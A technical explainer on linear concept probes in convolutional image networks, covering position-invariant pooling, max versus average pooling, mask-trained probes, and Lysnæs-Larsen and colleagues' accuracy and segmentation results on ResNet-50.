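Dark borders are black strips along the edges of an image, but the norms for this concept were high only at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that their images had too many borders at the top, so they retrained the probes for all three confounders on images randomly flipped horizontally, vertically or both. Accuracy improved for each concept, which supports the suspicion, but the norm maps hardly changed. The researchers were surprised that the network's activations seemed to encode dark borders asymmetrically. One possible reason is that convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to reflections. A filter that responds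 to a dark area above a light one does not respond in the same way to a light area above a dark one, so flipping an image doesn't simply flip its feature map.

Flipping is only a partial solution for a concept like the ruler. It can move a ruler from the lower left to any of the other three corners, but not towards the centre or along an edge. With 70 images, a flattened probe may have been trained on few or no rulers at some positions, and it cannot transfer what it learned elsewhere. Flipping also did not settle whether the melanoma network is sensitive to rulers. After the retraining, the confounders had significant TCAV scores in more layers, but the score for "ruler" was above the random baseline in one layer and below it in another. The two probes' accuracies differed by less than 1%, so there was no clear reason to trust one layer over the other.

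## How is a probe made indifferent to position?

Forcing a flattened probe's weights to be equal at every position is the most direct way to let it apply what it learned about rulers at one position to all the others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that this restriction turns it into a pooled probe.

### One weight per channel

Let z_chw be the activation of channel c in row h and column w, and v_chw the probe's weight for it. The restriction is v_chw = α_c for every h and w. Since α_c is the same at every position, it can move outside the sum over positions:

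v · z = Σ_c Σ_hw α_c z_chw = Σ_c α_c s_c, where s_c = Σ_hw z_chw

The number s_c is the total activation of channel c. Shifting the feature map moves the activations without changing their total, as long as none leave the grid, so the score stays the same. To train such a probe, one adds up each channel's activations and runs ordinary logistic regression on the totals.

Averaging works just as well as summing. On a 7 × 7 grid, the average is the total divided by 49, so a probe on averages with weights 49α gives the same scores as a probe on totals with weights α. The two weight vectors are identical once scaled to length 1. This equivalence holds for probes without regularisation, like those of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. A penalty on large weights would restrict the probe on averages more, unless the penalty were also rescaled.

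Pooling cuts the number of probe weights for ResNet-50's last feature map from 100,352 to 2,048. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute concept directions, lists larger feature maps in other networks, with 196,608 activations per image for one ConvNeXt layer and 1,064,448 for one RegNetY layer. Some software expects a weight for every position, so one can copy α_c to all positions of channel c.

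### A ball in the wrong corner

A layer might have a single channel on a 2 × 2 grid, with a value of 1 in the cell that contains a ball and 0 elsewhere. In every training image with a ball, the ball is at the top left, so the activations, read row by row, are (1, 0, 0, 0). Images without a ball give (0, 0, 0, 0).

Subtracting the mean of the second group from the mean of the first gives the flattened direction (1, 0, 0, 0). The two groups score 1 and 0, so a sensible threshold is 0.5. A new image with a ball at the bottom right has activations (0, 0, 0, 1) and scores 0, so the probe misses the ball. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights would miss it too, because only the first cell is ever active in the training images and the other three weights stay at zero.

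The pooled probe has one weight, which we can set to 1. The total is 1 for training images with a ball and 0 for those without. The new image also has a total of 1, so the probe detects the ball.

A pooled probe cannot learn "ball at the top left", because a ball in any other corner gives the same total. It also can't distinguish a ball with activation 1 in one cell from a faint response of 0.25 in all four. With several channels, it also loses the arrangement of features, so a window above a wheel gives the same totals as a window across the street from a wheel.

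Position can also help a probe detect a concept that has no fixed place. Suppose a channel responds to smooth blue surfaces, which are usually sky in the upper half of a photograph and water in the lower half. A flattened "sky" probe can give the channel a positive weight at the top and a negative weight at the bottom. A pooled probe needs another channel that distinguishes sky from water.

### Pooling the difference of means

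Pahde and colleagues call the difference between the two groups' mean activations a Pattern-CAV. They derive it by reversing the usual task. An ordinary probe predicts the label from the activations, whereas their method predicts each activation a_k from the label t. It fits a straight line by least squares and uses the slope as the weight:

v_k = cov(a_k, t) / var(t)

If t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, the best-fitting line passes through the mean of each group. The groups are one unit apart in t, so the slope is the difference between their means. Noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the label does not change the expected slope. The method is still in use. *ConEx* (2026), which produces heatmaps of concepts, computes its directions by the same subtraction.

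For a Pattern-CAV, it makes no difference whether one pools before or after the subtraction. With a bar for the mean over a group of images, and plus and minus signs for the groups with and without the concept,

s̄_c⁺ − s̄_c⁻ = Σ_hw (z̄_chw⁺ − z̄_chw⁻) = Σ_hw v_chw

Pooling the data therefore gives the same result as pooling the finished direction. In the ball example, the entries of (1, 0, 0, 0) add up to 1, which is the pooled probe's weight. Anyone who has stored a flattened Pattern-CAV can make it translation invariant by pooling it, and needs the images again only to set a new threshold. A difference of means has no bias term, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got the highest accuracy by placing the threshold halfway between the scores of the two group means.

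This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression. Adding up the weights of a flattened logistic probe gives a translation-invariant direction, but generally not the one logistic regression would find on the channel totals. The images nearest the boundary largely determine a logistic probe's direction, and pooling can change which images those are.

### Fewer directions that fit

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also argue that pooling helps by narrowing the choice of directions. With one weight per channel, the set of directions that exactly fit 100 training images has 1,948 dimensions instead of 100,252. Pooling excludes the directions that treat positions differently, for example by relying on a channel that happened to be active in the upper left corner of most positive images.

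But 1,948 dimensions still leave a lot of choice. In *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) calculated how many objects a linear classifier can separate under every possible labelling if it must give all shifted versions of an object the same label. For a feature map, the limit is one object per channel, plus one for the bias, provided that the channel averages have no special linear relationships. The limit for ResNet-50's last feature map is therefore 2,049 objects, and at twice this number the classifier can still separate half of all possible labellings. A pooled probe can therefore fit random labels on 100 images, just as a flattened one can. It can also use the road to detect cars, since roads activate channels too.

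A smaller space should at least make directions more consistent between training runs. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) tested this on six convolutional networks, including object detectors, in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. Their stability score multiplies how well the directions separate a concept from other concepts by the average cosine similarity between directions from different runs. They found that aggregating the activations to reduce the number of dimensions can improve stability, although directions that agree can still all be wrong. Chance similarity doesn't explain the improvement, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular in both 2,048 and 100,352 dimensions.

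Pooling is justified on the assumption that the network encodes concepts by channel rather than by combinations of channel and position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues base this assumption on the approximate equivariance of convolutional networks. If a car on the left of the image activates certain channels, it should activate the same channels when it is on the right, so one set of channel weights should be enough. They acknowledge that the equivariance is imperfect and that a network may also encode absolute positions.

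The assumption that position doesn't matter is safest at the last feature map of ResNet-50, because the network averages each channel over all positions before classifying the image. The gradient of a raw class score is therefore the same at every position in that map. A TCAV analysis of this layer depends only on the sum of a direction's weights in each channel, so differences between the weights on the left and right have no effect. In earlier layers, these differences can affect the TCAV score.

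A step along a pooled direction in those earlier layers adds a little of the "car" direction to every cell of the grid, including the sky, so the directional derivative doesn't measure how the class score would respond if only the car became more car-like.

### Training on shifted images

We can also keep the flattened probe and reduce its dependence on position by training it on shifted copies of each image. In an idealised version, we shift the feature map itself by whole cells, and anything that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. On a 7 × 7 grid this gives 49 versions of each image, so 100 images become 4,900 training examples.

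Farrell and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can classify all the shifted copies of images correctly exactly when one can classify each image's average over those copies correctly. If a probe puts all 49 copies of an image on the correct side, their average is on that side too. Conversely, suppose a probe classifies the averages correctly. If we average its weights over all shifts, the new weights give every copy of an image the score that the old weights gave to the average.

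The average of the 49 copies is a feature map in which every cell of a channel contains that channel's mean, so it holds the same information as the pooled activations. A probe trained on every shift therefore cannot separate any images that a pooled probe couldn't. It also has the same maximum-margin direction. Shifting the weights is equivalent to reordering the training examples, so it doesn't change the margin. Since there is only one maximum-margin direction, its weights must be equal at all positions. Pooling gives the same direction with one forty-ninth of the examples and weights.

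Shifting the photograph instead of the feature map can change the activations' values as well as their positions, and pooling doesn't undo the change in values. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows that average pooling makes the output invariant to shifts of the input only if the network's strides and filter sizes are suitable. Training a probe on shifted photographs exposes it to these changes, so it can learn to give less weight to the channels that vary most. The shifts must be the same for images with and without the concept, or the probe can use the blank strip at the edge to tell the two groups apart. One can also combine the two methods by training the probe on pooled activations from shifted photographs.

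This kind of training, called augmentation, can matter more than architecture when one trains the network itself. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) compared networks with different numbers of pooling layers and different filter sizes, and found that augmenting the training data was the most important factor in translation invariance, while both architectural choices had only a secondary effect. This result doesn't carry over directly to probes, because the network is already fixed and augmentation can only change how the probe reads it.

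Augmentation has the advantage of applying to more than shifts and convolutional networks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that one could train probes on language models to ignore spelling mistakes or capital letters in the same way. But they warn that a robustness test loses its diagnostic value if it uses the same transformations as the training.

### Average or maximum?

The maximum of a channel is also unaffected by shifts of the feature map, but it preserves different information from the average. Suppose a channel on a 7 × 7 grid has an activation of 5 wherever the object is and 0.2 everywhere else:

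| Feature map | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No object | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| Object in 1 cell | 0.298 | 5 |
| Object in 4 cells | 0.592 | 5 |
| Object in 16 cells | 1.767 | 5 |
| No object, one stray cell at 6 | 0.318 | 6 |

An object in a single cell barely raises the average. An empty image with a background of 0.3 instead of 0.2 would have a higher average than the image with the small object. The maximum separates these two images easily, since it is 5 for the image with the object and 0.3 for the empty one.

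The maximum also stays the same when the object grows, while the average rises almost sixfold between 1 cell and 16. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore expect max pooling to make probes invariant to size as well as position, but they did not test this. Their reasoning depends on the channel having a constant activation across the whole object. If a channel responds to wheels of a certain width, moving the camera closer to a car could change the maximum.

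Because the maximum depends on a single cell, one stray activation can distort it. In the last row of the table, such an activation gives the empty image a higher maximum than any image with the object. A probe on averages could still separate this image from the one with a 16-cell object, since their averages are 0.318 and 1.767. Neither method helps when the object fills only one cell, because the stray activation looks just like a slightly stronger object.

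Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski faced the same choice in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), where they grouped images by the similarity of their activations. They describe the maximum as a feature's peak strength and the average as its amount, and warn that small but strongly activating features can compromise the maximum. One of their alternatives is to keep the standard deviation along with the average. The standard deviation is about 0.68 in the table's one-cell case and zero for a uniform map with the same average. A probe that used both the average and the standard deviation would need two weights per channel.

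Work on concept directions has used max pooling before. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) applied it to the last convolutional layer of three networks to find the directions of unwanted features, such as a timestamp in a photograph, and then trained the networks to ignore those features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that they gave no explicit reason for pooling and suggests that it was probably meant to reduce noise. The reproducibility study tuned the choice between average and max pooling as a hyperparameter.

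The two kinds of direction still differed after pooling. In VGG16, the covariance between max-pooled activations and labels, which has the same direction as a Pattern-CAV, had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change caused by the unwanted feature. For regression probes and support vector machines on the same activations, the similarity was below 0.6. The comparison favours the difference of means, as do the later experiments of Pahde and colleagues. It also shows that a pooled probe can still point well away from the concept.

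Switching from the average to the maximum also changes the balance between channels. In the table, the one-cell object raises the average by about 0.098 and the maximum by 4.8, 49 times as much. A feature that fills the grid raises both by 4.8. A Pattern-CAV computed on maxima therefore gives relatively more weight to compact features. Rescaling a channel has the opposite effect on logistic regression. Pahde and colleagues proved that doubling one channel's activations doubles its weight in a Pattern-CAV but halves it in an unregularised logistic probe.

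Max pooling also makes it harder to get a concept direction from a probe, rather than just a detector. With average pooling, the score is a linear function of the whole feature map, so the same direction raises it fastest in every image. Under max pooling, a small change to the feature map affects the score only at the cell where each channel peaks, and these cells differ from image to image. Copying the probe's weights to all positions still gives a usable direction, but it isn't the exact gradient of the score.

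### A map from a pooled probe

Although a pooled linear probe returns one number per image, its weights can still produce an attribution map. Applying them to the activations at each position gives

φ_hw = b/(HW) + Σ_c α_c z_chw

where b is the probe's bias and HW the number of positions. Adding up φ_hw over the grid gives back the score on the channel totals, α · s + b. For the ball at the bottom right, with b = −0.5, the map is −0.125 in three cells and 0.875 in the fourth, which add up to 0.5. The probe detects the ball from the total, and the map shows where it is.

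Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues spread the bias over the grid because it can be large enough to determine the prediction. If they left it out, every cell might be positive even though the probe's answer is "no". For display, they enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, smooth it and keep only the positive values.

A pooled probe does the same calculation at each position as a per-location probe, which Schwalbe describes as a convolution with a 1 × 1 filter. The two probes can have the same number of weights and produce maps in the same way, but a pooled probe's training loss depends only on the sum of the map. The loss is the same whether the car cells in a photograph add 4 to the score and the road cells add nothing, or the car cells add 1 and the road cells add 3.

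## How is a probe tied to the region where the concept appears?

A segmentation mask can distinguish these two maps because it gives the loss a target for every cell instead of one for the whole photograph. If 3 points of a probe's score come from road cells outside the car's outline, the loss penalises the probe at each of those cells, even when the total is right.

### From single channels to weighted mixtures

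In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues used masks to score single channels, without training anything. For each channel, they found the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole dataset. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the mask, kept the area above that level and compared it with the concept's mask. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because the 0.5% rule limits how high the score can go. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels, even a channel that is active only inside the concept reaches an IoU of at most about 0.1.

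Single channels match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of channels do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The rotation preserves all the information but turns each channel into a mixture of the old ones. After it, the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one channel fell by 80%.

Net2Vec, which followed in 2018, learns a mixture of channels instead of using a random one. It trains a linear classifier to label each grid position "concept" or "background", with one weight per channel and the same weights at every position. Schwalbe describes this as a reversal, because Network Dissection started with a channel and looked for matching concepts, while Net2Vec starts with a concept and looks for a matching combination of channels. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings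 for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, still treat Net2Vec as the state of the art for outlining a concept with a single direction.

One position may contain too little of an object to identify it. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) probed a small traffic-sign classifier for digits. The lower half of a "3" looks like the lower half of a "5", so a probe needs to cover the whole digit. They gave the probe a window three positions wide and four high, and trained it to predict whether the window was centred on a digit. Such a probe still gives the same answer wherever the digit is, but it has twelve weights per channel instead of one, and its direction applies to a small patch of the grid.

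### Training on the outline

The mask-trained probe of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, which they call a Segmentation-CAV, follows Net2Vec with a simpler loss. On the mask, which they shrink to the feature map's grid, m_hw is 1 in cells that contain the concept and 0 elsewhere. Images without the concept have a mask of zeros. The attribution map has the same form as the pooled probe's, but without the bias and with weights that can differ between positions:

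φ_hw = Σ_c v_chw z_chw

The sigmoid function σ turns each φ_hw into a probability, and training minimises the cross-entropy averaged over all cells and all images:

L_seg = −(1/HW) Σ_hw [m_hw log σ(φ_hw) + (1 − m_hw) log(1 − σ(φ_hw))], averaged over the images

The loss at each cell depends only on that cell's weights, so a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels gives 49 separate logistic regressions, each with 2,048 weights and 100 training examples. Each regression can normally fit its labels perfectly, so masks alone do not make the direction any better determined. If no training photograph has a car in the top left cell, the weights there learn only to predict that no car is present.

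When the weights are shared across positions, so that v_chw = α_c, the 100 photographs supply 4,900 labelled cells for 2,048 weights. Neighbouring cells resemble each other, so they provide fewer than 4,900 independent constraints. Even so, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, and the direction that training finds depends far more on the data.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that substituting the pooled score α · s into the mask loss gives the translation-invariant version. Taken literally, this can't work, because the pooled score is one number per image and the mask has 49 targets, one per cell. The probe would have to give every cell the same probability, and its best prediction would be the fraction of cells that the concept covers. It would therefore learn the concept's size but not its outline. The constraint makes sense if we apply it to the attribution map instead, which gives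 a per-location probe like Net2Vec. The map is then equivariant, and its sum is invariant.

The mask loss has no bias term, which affects the direction the probe learns. Suppose "car" covers 10% of the cells in half of the photographs. Only 5% of all cells are then positive, so a cell we know nothing about should score ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. A bias could supply this number. Without one, the probe has to put negative weights on channels that are active nearly everywhere, since the activations in this layer are never negative. Those weights become part of the "car" direction, although they reflect how rare car cells are rather than what cars look like. Training a bias for the cells along with the weights would avoid this.

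Net2Vec deals with the rarity of positive cells by weighting them. If the concept covers a fraction q of the image, the training maximises the average over all cells of

(1 − q) m_hw σ(φ_hw) + q (1 − m_hw)(1 − σ(φ_hw))

At q = 0.1, a concept cell counts nine times as much as a background cell, so the two groups have equal total weight. But this formula has no logarithm, and the sigmoid is nearly flat for large positive or negative scores, so a cell with a large score of the wrong sign barely changes the probe's weights. This affected the probes that Mikriukov and colleagues trained with this loss, one per image. In one layer of the object detector YOLOv5, 73% of the probes had no overlap with the mask after training when all their weights started at 1, compared with 22% when the weights started at 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

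Cross-entropy still gives a strong gradient on cells where the probe is confidently wrong, but training with it can be slow. Schwalbe and Schels found a mean IoU of only 0.09 for the digit "3" when they trained their window probe with cross-entropy from scratch. It rose to 0.47 when they first trained the weights on equal numbers of windows with and without the digit. Cross-entropy with a linear filter has no local minima worse than the global one, so a difference this large suggests that training from scratch stopped well short of the best solution.

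### Wheels and shiny metal

Masks also change what the direction represents. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked at the photographs of cars whose activations best matched the direction of each "car" probe. These were street scenes with cars, road and buildings for the ordinary probe, and close views of shiny car bodies for the mask-trained probe. In the attribution maps, the ordinary probe often responded to the lower parts of cars, such as the wheels, and to the road beneath them, while the mask-trained probe responded more evenly across the car. When they generated images to match the directions for other concepts, the images for the mask-trained probes similarly had less water around boats and less grass or hay around horses.

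The loss explains much of this. Suppose one photograph has a car covering 10 of its 49 cells, and another shows a kitchen with no car. A wheel feature is active in 2 of the car cells and nowhere else. A shiny-metal feature is active in 9 of the car cells, 1 other cell of that photograph and 3 cells of the kitchen. Wheels are the safer clue for telling the photographs apart, because another kitchen might have as much shiny metal as a car. But if we use each feature to mark the car's cells, the wheel feature gets 8 cells wrong and the shiny-metal feature gets 5 wrong. The lowest cross-entropy that each feature can reach on its own, with a bias, is about 0.28 per cell for wheels and 0.14 for shiny metal. The mask loss therefore favours the feature that fills the object, even if it is less specific to cars.

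The same loss penalizes a probe that uses road as evidence of a car. In every photograph of a car on a street, the mask labels the road cells outside the car's outline as negative. These cells are hard negatives from the same scene, which an image-level label can't provide.

Image-level training is known to favour an object's most distinctive parts. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, which applies the weights of a network's final classifier at every position of its last feature map. The maps highlighted the head for dog breeds and hens, and the plates for "barbell". *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that widely used methods of this kind still tend to emphasise an object's most discriminative regions.

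The type of pooling also affects how well a network locates objects. Zhou and colleagues argue that training with average pooling encourages a network to detect every telltale part of an object, because each one raises the average, while with max pooling only the strongest part affects the score. In their experiments with GoogLeNet, the two versions classified images about equally well, but average pooling located objects slightly better. With five guesses per image, its localization error was 43%, compared with 45% for max pooling.

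Labelling each image individually can also improve spatial alignment without masks. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared this approach with giving every bird of a species the same labels for concepts such as "yellow wing". With species-wide labels, the model often responded to the bird's head even for concepts unrelated to the head, presumably because the head helps to identify the species and the species determines the label. With individual labels, the response moved closer to the relevant body part. The illustrations cover only a few selected concepts, but they are consistent with the study's measurements of the distance between responses and marked points on the body.

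Because the mask loss counts cells, it also gives more weight to large objects. A nearby car that fills 25 cells contributes 25 times as many positive examples as a distant car that fills one, and most of its cells show plain bodywork. The "car" direction may therefore be biased towards nearby cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead attribute the large cars among the best-matching photographs to their similarity measure, which also favours large objects because it adds up all positions.

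Mikriukov and colleagues found that near, mid-distance and distant cars form separate groups inside several networks. They trained a direction for each image and clustered these directions. The average direction of each cluster outlined cars at one range of distances. A single direction for all cars is a compromise between these groups. In the experience of Mikriukov and colleagues, training on 50 to 100 images is enough to average out the smaller groups, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 images of each concept.

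### From a cell's score to the image's score

The pooled probe's map, with the bias spread over the grid, also works for probes with separate weights at each position if α_c is replaced with v_chw. The cells still add up to the probe's score for the image, v · z + b. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call the result a concept localisation map. Many methods for highlighting parts of an image multiply each activation by the gradient of the score. For a linear probe, the gradient with respect to z_chw is v_chw, so the two approaches agree and the map needs no approximation.

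For class activation maps, Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected classification. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention subtracting each activation's average over a set of reference images as another alternative to spreading the bias. This would correct for channels that are usually active at a given position, but requires choosing the reference images.

A mask-trained probe has no bias from training, so one is set afterwards from the midpoint, as for the difference of means. Suppose that a probe gives a car cell a score of 2 and every other cell a score of −1. On a 7 × 7 grid, a photograph with a car in one cell has a total of 2 − 48 = −46, and one without a car has a total of −49. The midpoint is −47.5, so b = 47.5, which adds about 0.97 to each cell when divided equally among the 49 cells. The car cell's score becomes 2.97 and every other cell's becomes −0.03.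 These scores add up to 1.5, which is positive, so the probe correctly detects the car.

The example also shows why a probe can outline an object well but detect it poorly. If the background of another photograph scores −1.1 per cell instead of −1, its 48 cells lower the total by 4.8, more than the 3 points that separate a photograph with a car from one without. The probe then misses the car, although the car's cell is still the only one with a positive score. The mask loss barely changes, because −1 and −1.1 are both reasonable scores for background. Classifying the image by its highest-scoring cell would avoid this problem, but would make the result sensitive to a single stray cell.

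### Mixed and Joint directions

If image-level training finds telltale parts and masks favour features that fill the object, one might want a direction that does some of both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried two ways to get one. The first, the Mixed direction, is a weighted average of the ordinary direction and the mask-trained direction, both scaled to length 1:

v_mix = β v_clf + (1 − β) v_seg, with β = 0.5

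Because the attribution map is linear in the weights, the Mixed direction's map is the average of the ordinary and mask-trained probes' maps, apart from a final rescaling and the bias. If the ordinary probe gives a road cell a score of 1 and the mask-trained probe gives it 0, the Mixed direction gives it 0.5. Mixing therefore lowers the road's score without removing it, unless the mask-trained probe gives the road a negative score. If the two original directions are perpendicular, the Mixed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

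The second, the Joint direction, comes from training one set of weights on both losses at once:

L_joint = γ L_clf + (1 − γ) L_seg, with γ = 0.99

Here L_clf is the ordinary image-level cross-entropy. A Joint direction can use features that neither of the separate probes picked up, whereas a Mixed direction always lies in the plane spanned by those two probes' directions.

With a weight of 0.99 on the image-level loss, the mask loss can still influence the probe late in training. At the start, the imbalance is even larger than the weight implies, because the image's score adds up all the cells while the mask loss averages over them. But once the probe separates the training images with a wide margin, the image-level loss nearly vanishes and has little effect on the probe's weights. With enough further training, the mask loss can then steer the probe toward one of the many directions that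 classify these images correctly. This may be one reason why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found Joint directions hard to train reliably across concepts. They consider the Mixed direction more dependable and thought its maps included slightly less background.

*PixelCAM* (2025), a method for locating cancer in microscope images, also trains on both kinds of target at once, but it uses one classifier for the image and another for individual positions. It trains the underlying network together with both classifiers. This isn't an option for someone who wants a single direction in a fixed network.

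### What masks require

Drawing the masks by hand takes much longer than giving each photograph a yes-or-no label. *PixelCAM* avoids this by taking its position labels from the map of a classifier trained on image-level labels. Doing the same for a concept probe would partly defeat the purpose, because the probe would learn to reproduce whatever the first map highlights, such as wheels and road.

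The grid limits how much of a mask the probe can use. A square object at Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' 1% size limit is about 22 pixels wide. When it is centred where four cells of a 7 × 7 grid meet, it covers only 12% of each. If a cell counts as positive only when the object covers at least half of it, the shrunken mask is empty and the probe trains on the photograph as if it contained no car. If any overlap is enough, four cells that are mostly background count as car.

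Mikriukov and colleagues instead rescale both the mask and the activations to 100 × 100, to balance accuracy and computing time. This keeps small objects in the mask, but enlarging the activations adds no detail to them. A layer with a finer grid would help more. Zhou and colleagues removed several late layers from GoogLeNet, which raised the resolution of its last feature map from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The modified network classified images slightly worse than the original but located objects better, with a localisation error of 43% compared with 49%. They attribute the original's weaker localisation to its coarse grid, although they had also added a convolutional layer and retrained the network. Probing an earlier layer of an unmodified network also gives a finer grid, but concepts such as "car" are usually harder for a linear classifier to detect there.

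Even a perfect mask can't ensure that the probe uses only the object, because the large receptive fields of late layers mix information about the surroundings into the object's cells. If a channel is more active at objects standing on a road than at the road itself, the mask loss will train the probe to use it, because the channel is active in the right cells. Conversely, a road cell next to a car may contain strong traces of the car, and because the mask labels that cell as background, the probe learns to give those traces less weight.

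Some concepts have no outline. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the example of a greyscale image, for which an ordinary probe works but a mask-trained probe is unsuitable. A mask filled with ones would not distinguish one part of the image from another, and the probe would have to recognise the lack of colour separately in every cell.

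## How much do the two changes improve a concept direction?

Sharing weights across positions slightly improves concept directions on most measures. Training on masks makes a probe depend less on the background, but also makes it much worse at detecting the concept in ordinary photographs. Both findings come from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who trained five kinds of probe, once with separate weights for every position and once with shared weights: the ordinary logistic probe, the difference of means, the mask-trained probe, and the Mixed and Joint directions, which combine ordinary and mask training.

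They again used 50 training photographs with each Broden object and 50 without it, and ran the whole experiment five times. The activations came from the first of the three blocks in ResNet-50's last stage. This block's output has the same shape as the last feature map, so a probe has 100,352 weights if each position has its own and 2,048 if all positions share them.

### Accuracy on ordinary and altered photographs

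Accuracy is the share of N test images that the probe classifies correctly:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i], where ŷ_i = 1 if v · z_i + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here y_i is 1 if image i contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Hard accuracy uses the same formula on test images whose backgrounds the researchers replaced with random photographs that don't contain the concept. Most photographs of horses show pastures, for example, so a probe that relies on grass will do well on ordinary photographs but badly on a horse on a beach.

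In each table cell, the first number is for separate weights and the second is for shared weights. The segmentation score (formula below) is the share of a probe's positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline.

| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 → 0.848 | 0.551 → 0.571 | 0.161 → 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 → 0.823 | 0.535 → 0.539 | 0.143 → 0.155 |
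| Mask-trained | 0.633 → 0.728 | 0.590 → 0.607 | 0.231 → 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.831 → 0.848 | 0.571 → 0.586 | 0.193 → 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.815 → 0.821 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.147 → 0.152 |

Sharing weights raised both kinds of accuracy for all five methods, but some of the gains were small. Hard accuracy rose by 0.004 for the difference of means and by 0.003 for the Joint direction, both less than the standard deviation between repeats, which was about 0.006. The ordinary probe's gain of 0.020 is well above that. Shared weights would be preferable even at equal accuracy, because the probe needs only 1/49 as many weights.

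The mask-trained probe's accuracy rose most, probably because each position has only 100 examples to learn from when weights are separate. If the researchers put the pooled score into the mask loss, as they write, some of the gain would instead come from training on whole images rather than single cells. Sharing weights also changed the images they generated for mask-trained directions but hardly changed those for the other methods.

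Masks affected hard accuracy more than sharing did. Compared with the ordinary probe, mask training with separate weights raised hard accuracy by 0.039 but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.196. With shared weights, it raised hard accuracy by 0.036 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.120. The Mixed direction with shared weights largely avoided this trade-off. It matched the ordinary probe's accuracy of 0.848 and had a hard accuracy of 0.586, compared with the probe's 0.571. The Joint direction did worse than the ordinary probe in every column, which fits the researchers' difficulty in training it.

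### Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

Even the best hard accuracy, 0.607, is closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to the accuracy of an ordinary probe on ordinary photographs.

This low score is hard to interpret because the researchers don't explain how they altered the test images without the concept, which have no object to cut out. Suppose they used ordinary photographs, and the ordinary probe still rejected 83% of them. An overall score of 0.551 would then mean that it recognised only about 27% of the pasted objects. The probe might not respond to the objects, or the new backgrounds might lower all its scores, so that most fall below a threshold chosen for ordinary photographs. The area under the ROC curve would help to separate these explanations, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the images.

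Pasted photographs are also unfamiliar to the network for reasons unrelated to context. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, warn that altered test images can lie outside the training distribution and make a model's predictions unreliable. To control for this, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "vehicle", and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random backgrounds.

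Accuracy therefore fell by 19.9 points in total, 13.9 of them while the background still matched the class. Only the remaining 6.0 points reflect the change from matching to random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues note that pasting also left rough edges around the object and small traces of its original background.

A similar control for concept probes would paste each horse onto the background of another horse photograph as well as onto a random one. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses this pairing to study image classifiers, keeping the object's pixels, position and scale the same in both versions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used only random backgrounds, so we can't tell how much of the ordinary probe's drop from 0.829 to 0.551 is due to the missing context and how much to the pasting. The ranking of the probes is more reliable than the size of the drop because all of them were tested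 on the same altered images, though some could be more sensitive to pasted edges than others.

Part of the drop may also come from the network. ResNet-50's classifier makes more mistakes on pasted objects, which suggests that the network's late activations represent them less clearly and so leave a probe less information to use.

Masks can also create training images with new backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and it classified such images 17.3 percentage points more accurately than a network trained on the original images. One could train an ordinary concept probe the same way. The comparison doesn't include such a probe, so it can't show that training on the outline is the best use of masks. Hard accuracy wouldn't be an independent test for this probe, though, because training and testing would use the same kind of alteration.

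### Evidence inside the outline

The segmentation score starts from the attribution map φ with the bias spread evenly over the grid. Setting its negative values to zero gives φ⁺. If m is the object's mask, the score over N images is

S = (1/N) Σ_i [Σ_hw m_i,hw φ⁺_i,hw / Σ_hw φ⁺_i,hw]

The ratio equals 1 if all the positive evidence lies inside the outline. Arras and colleagues had proposed the same ratio as "relevance mass accuracy", and other researchers call it the energy pointing game. Unlike intersection over union, it doesn't require the evidence to cover the whole object. A "car" probe that responds only to wheels can score 1, but it would score lower if it also responded to the road.

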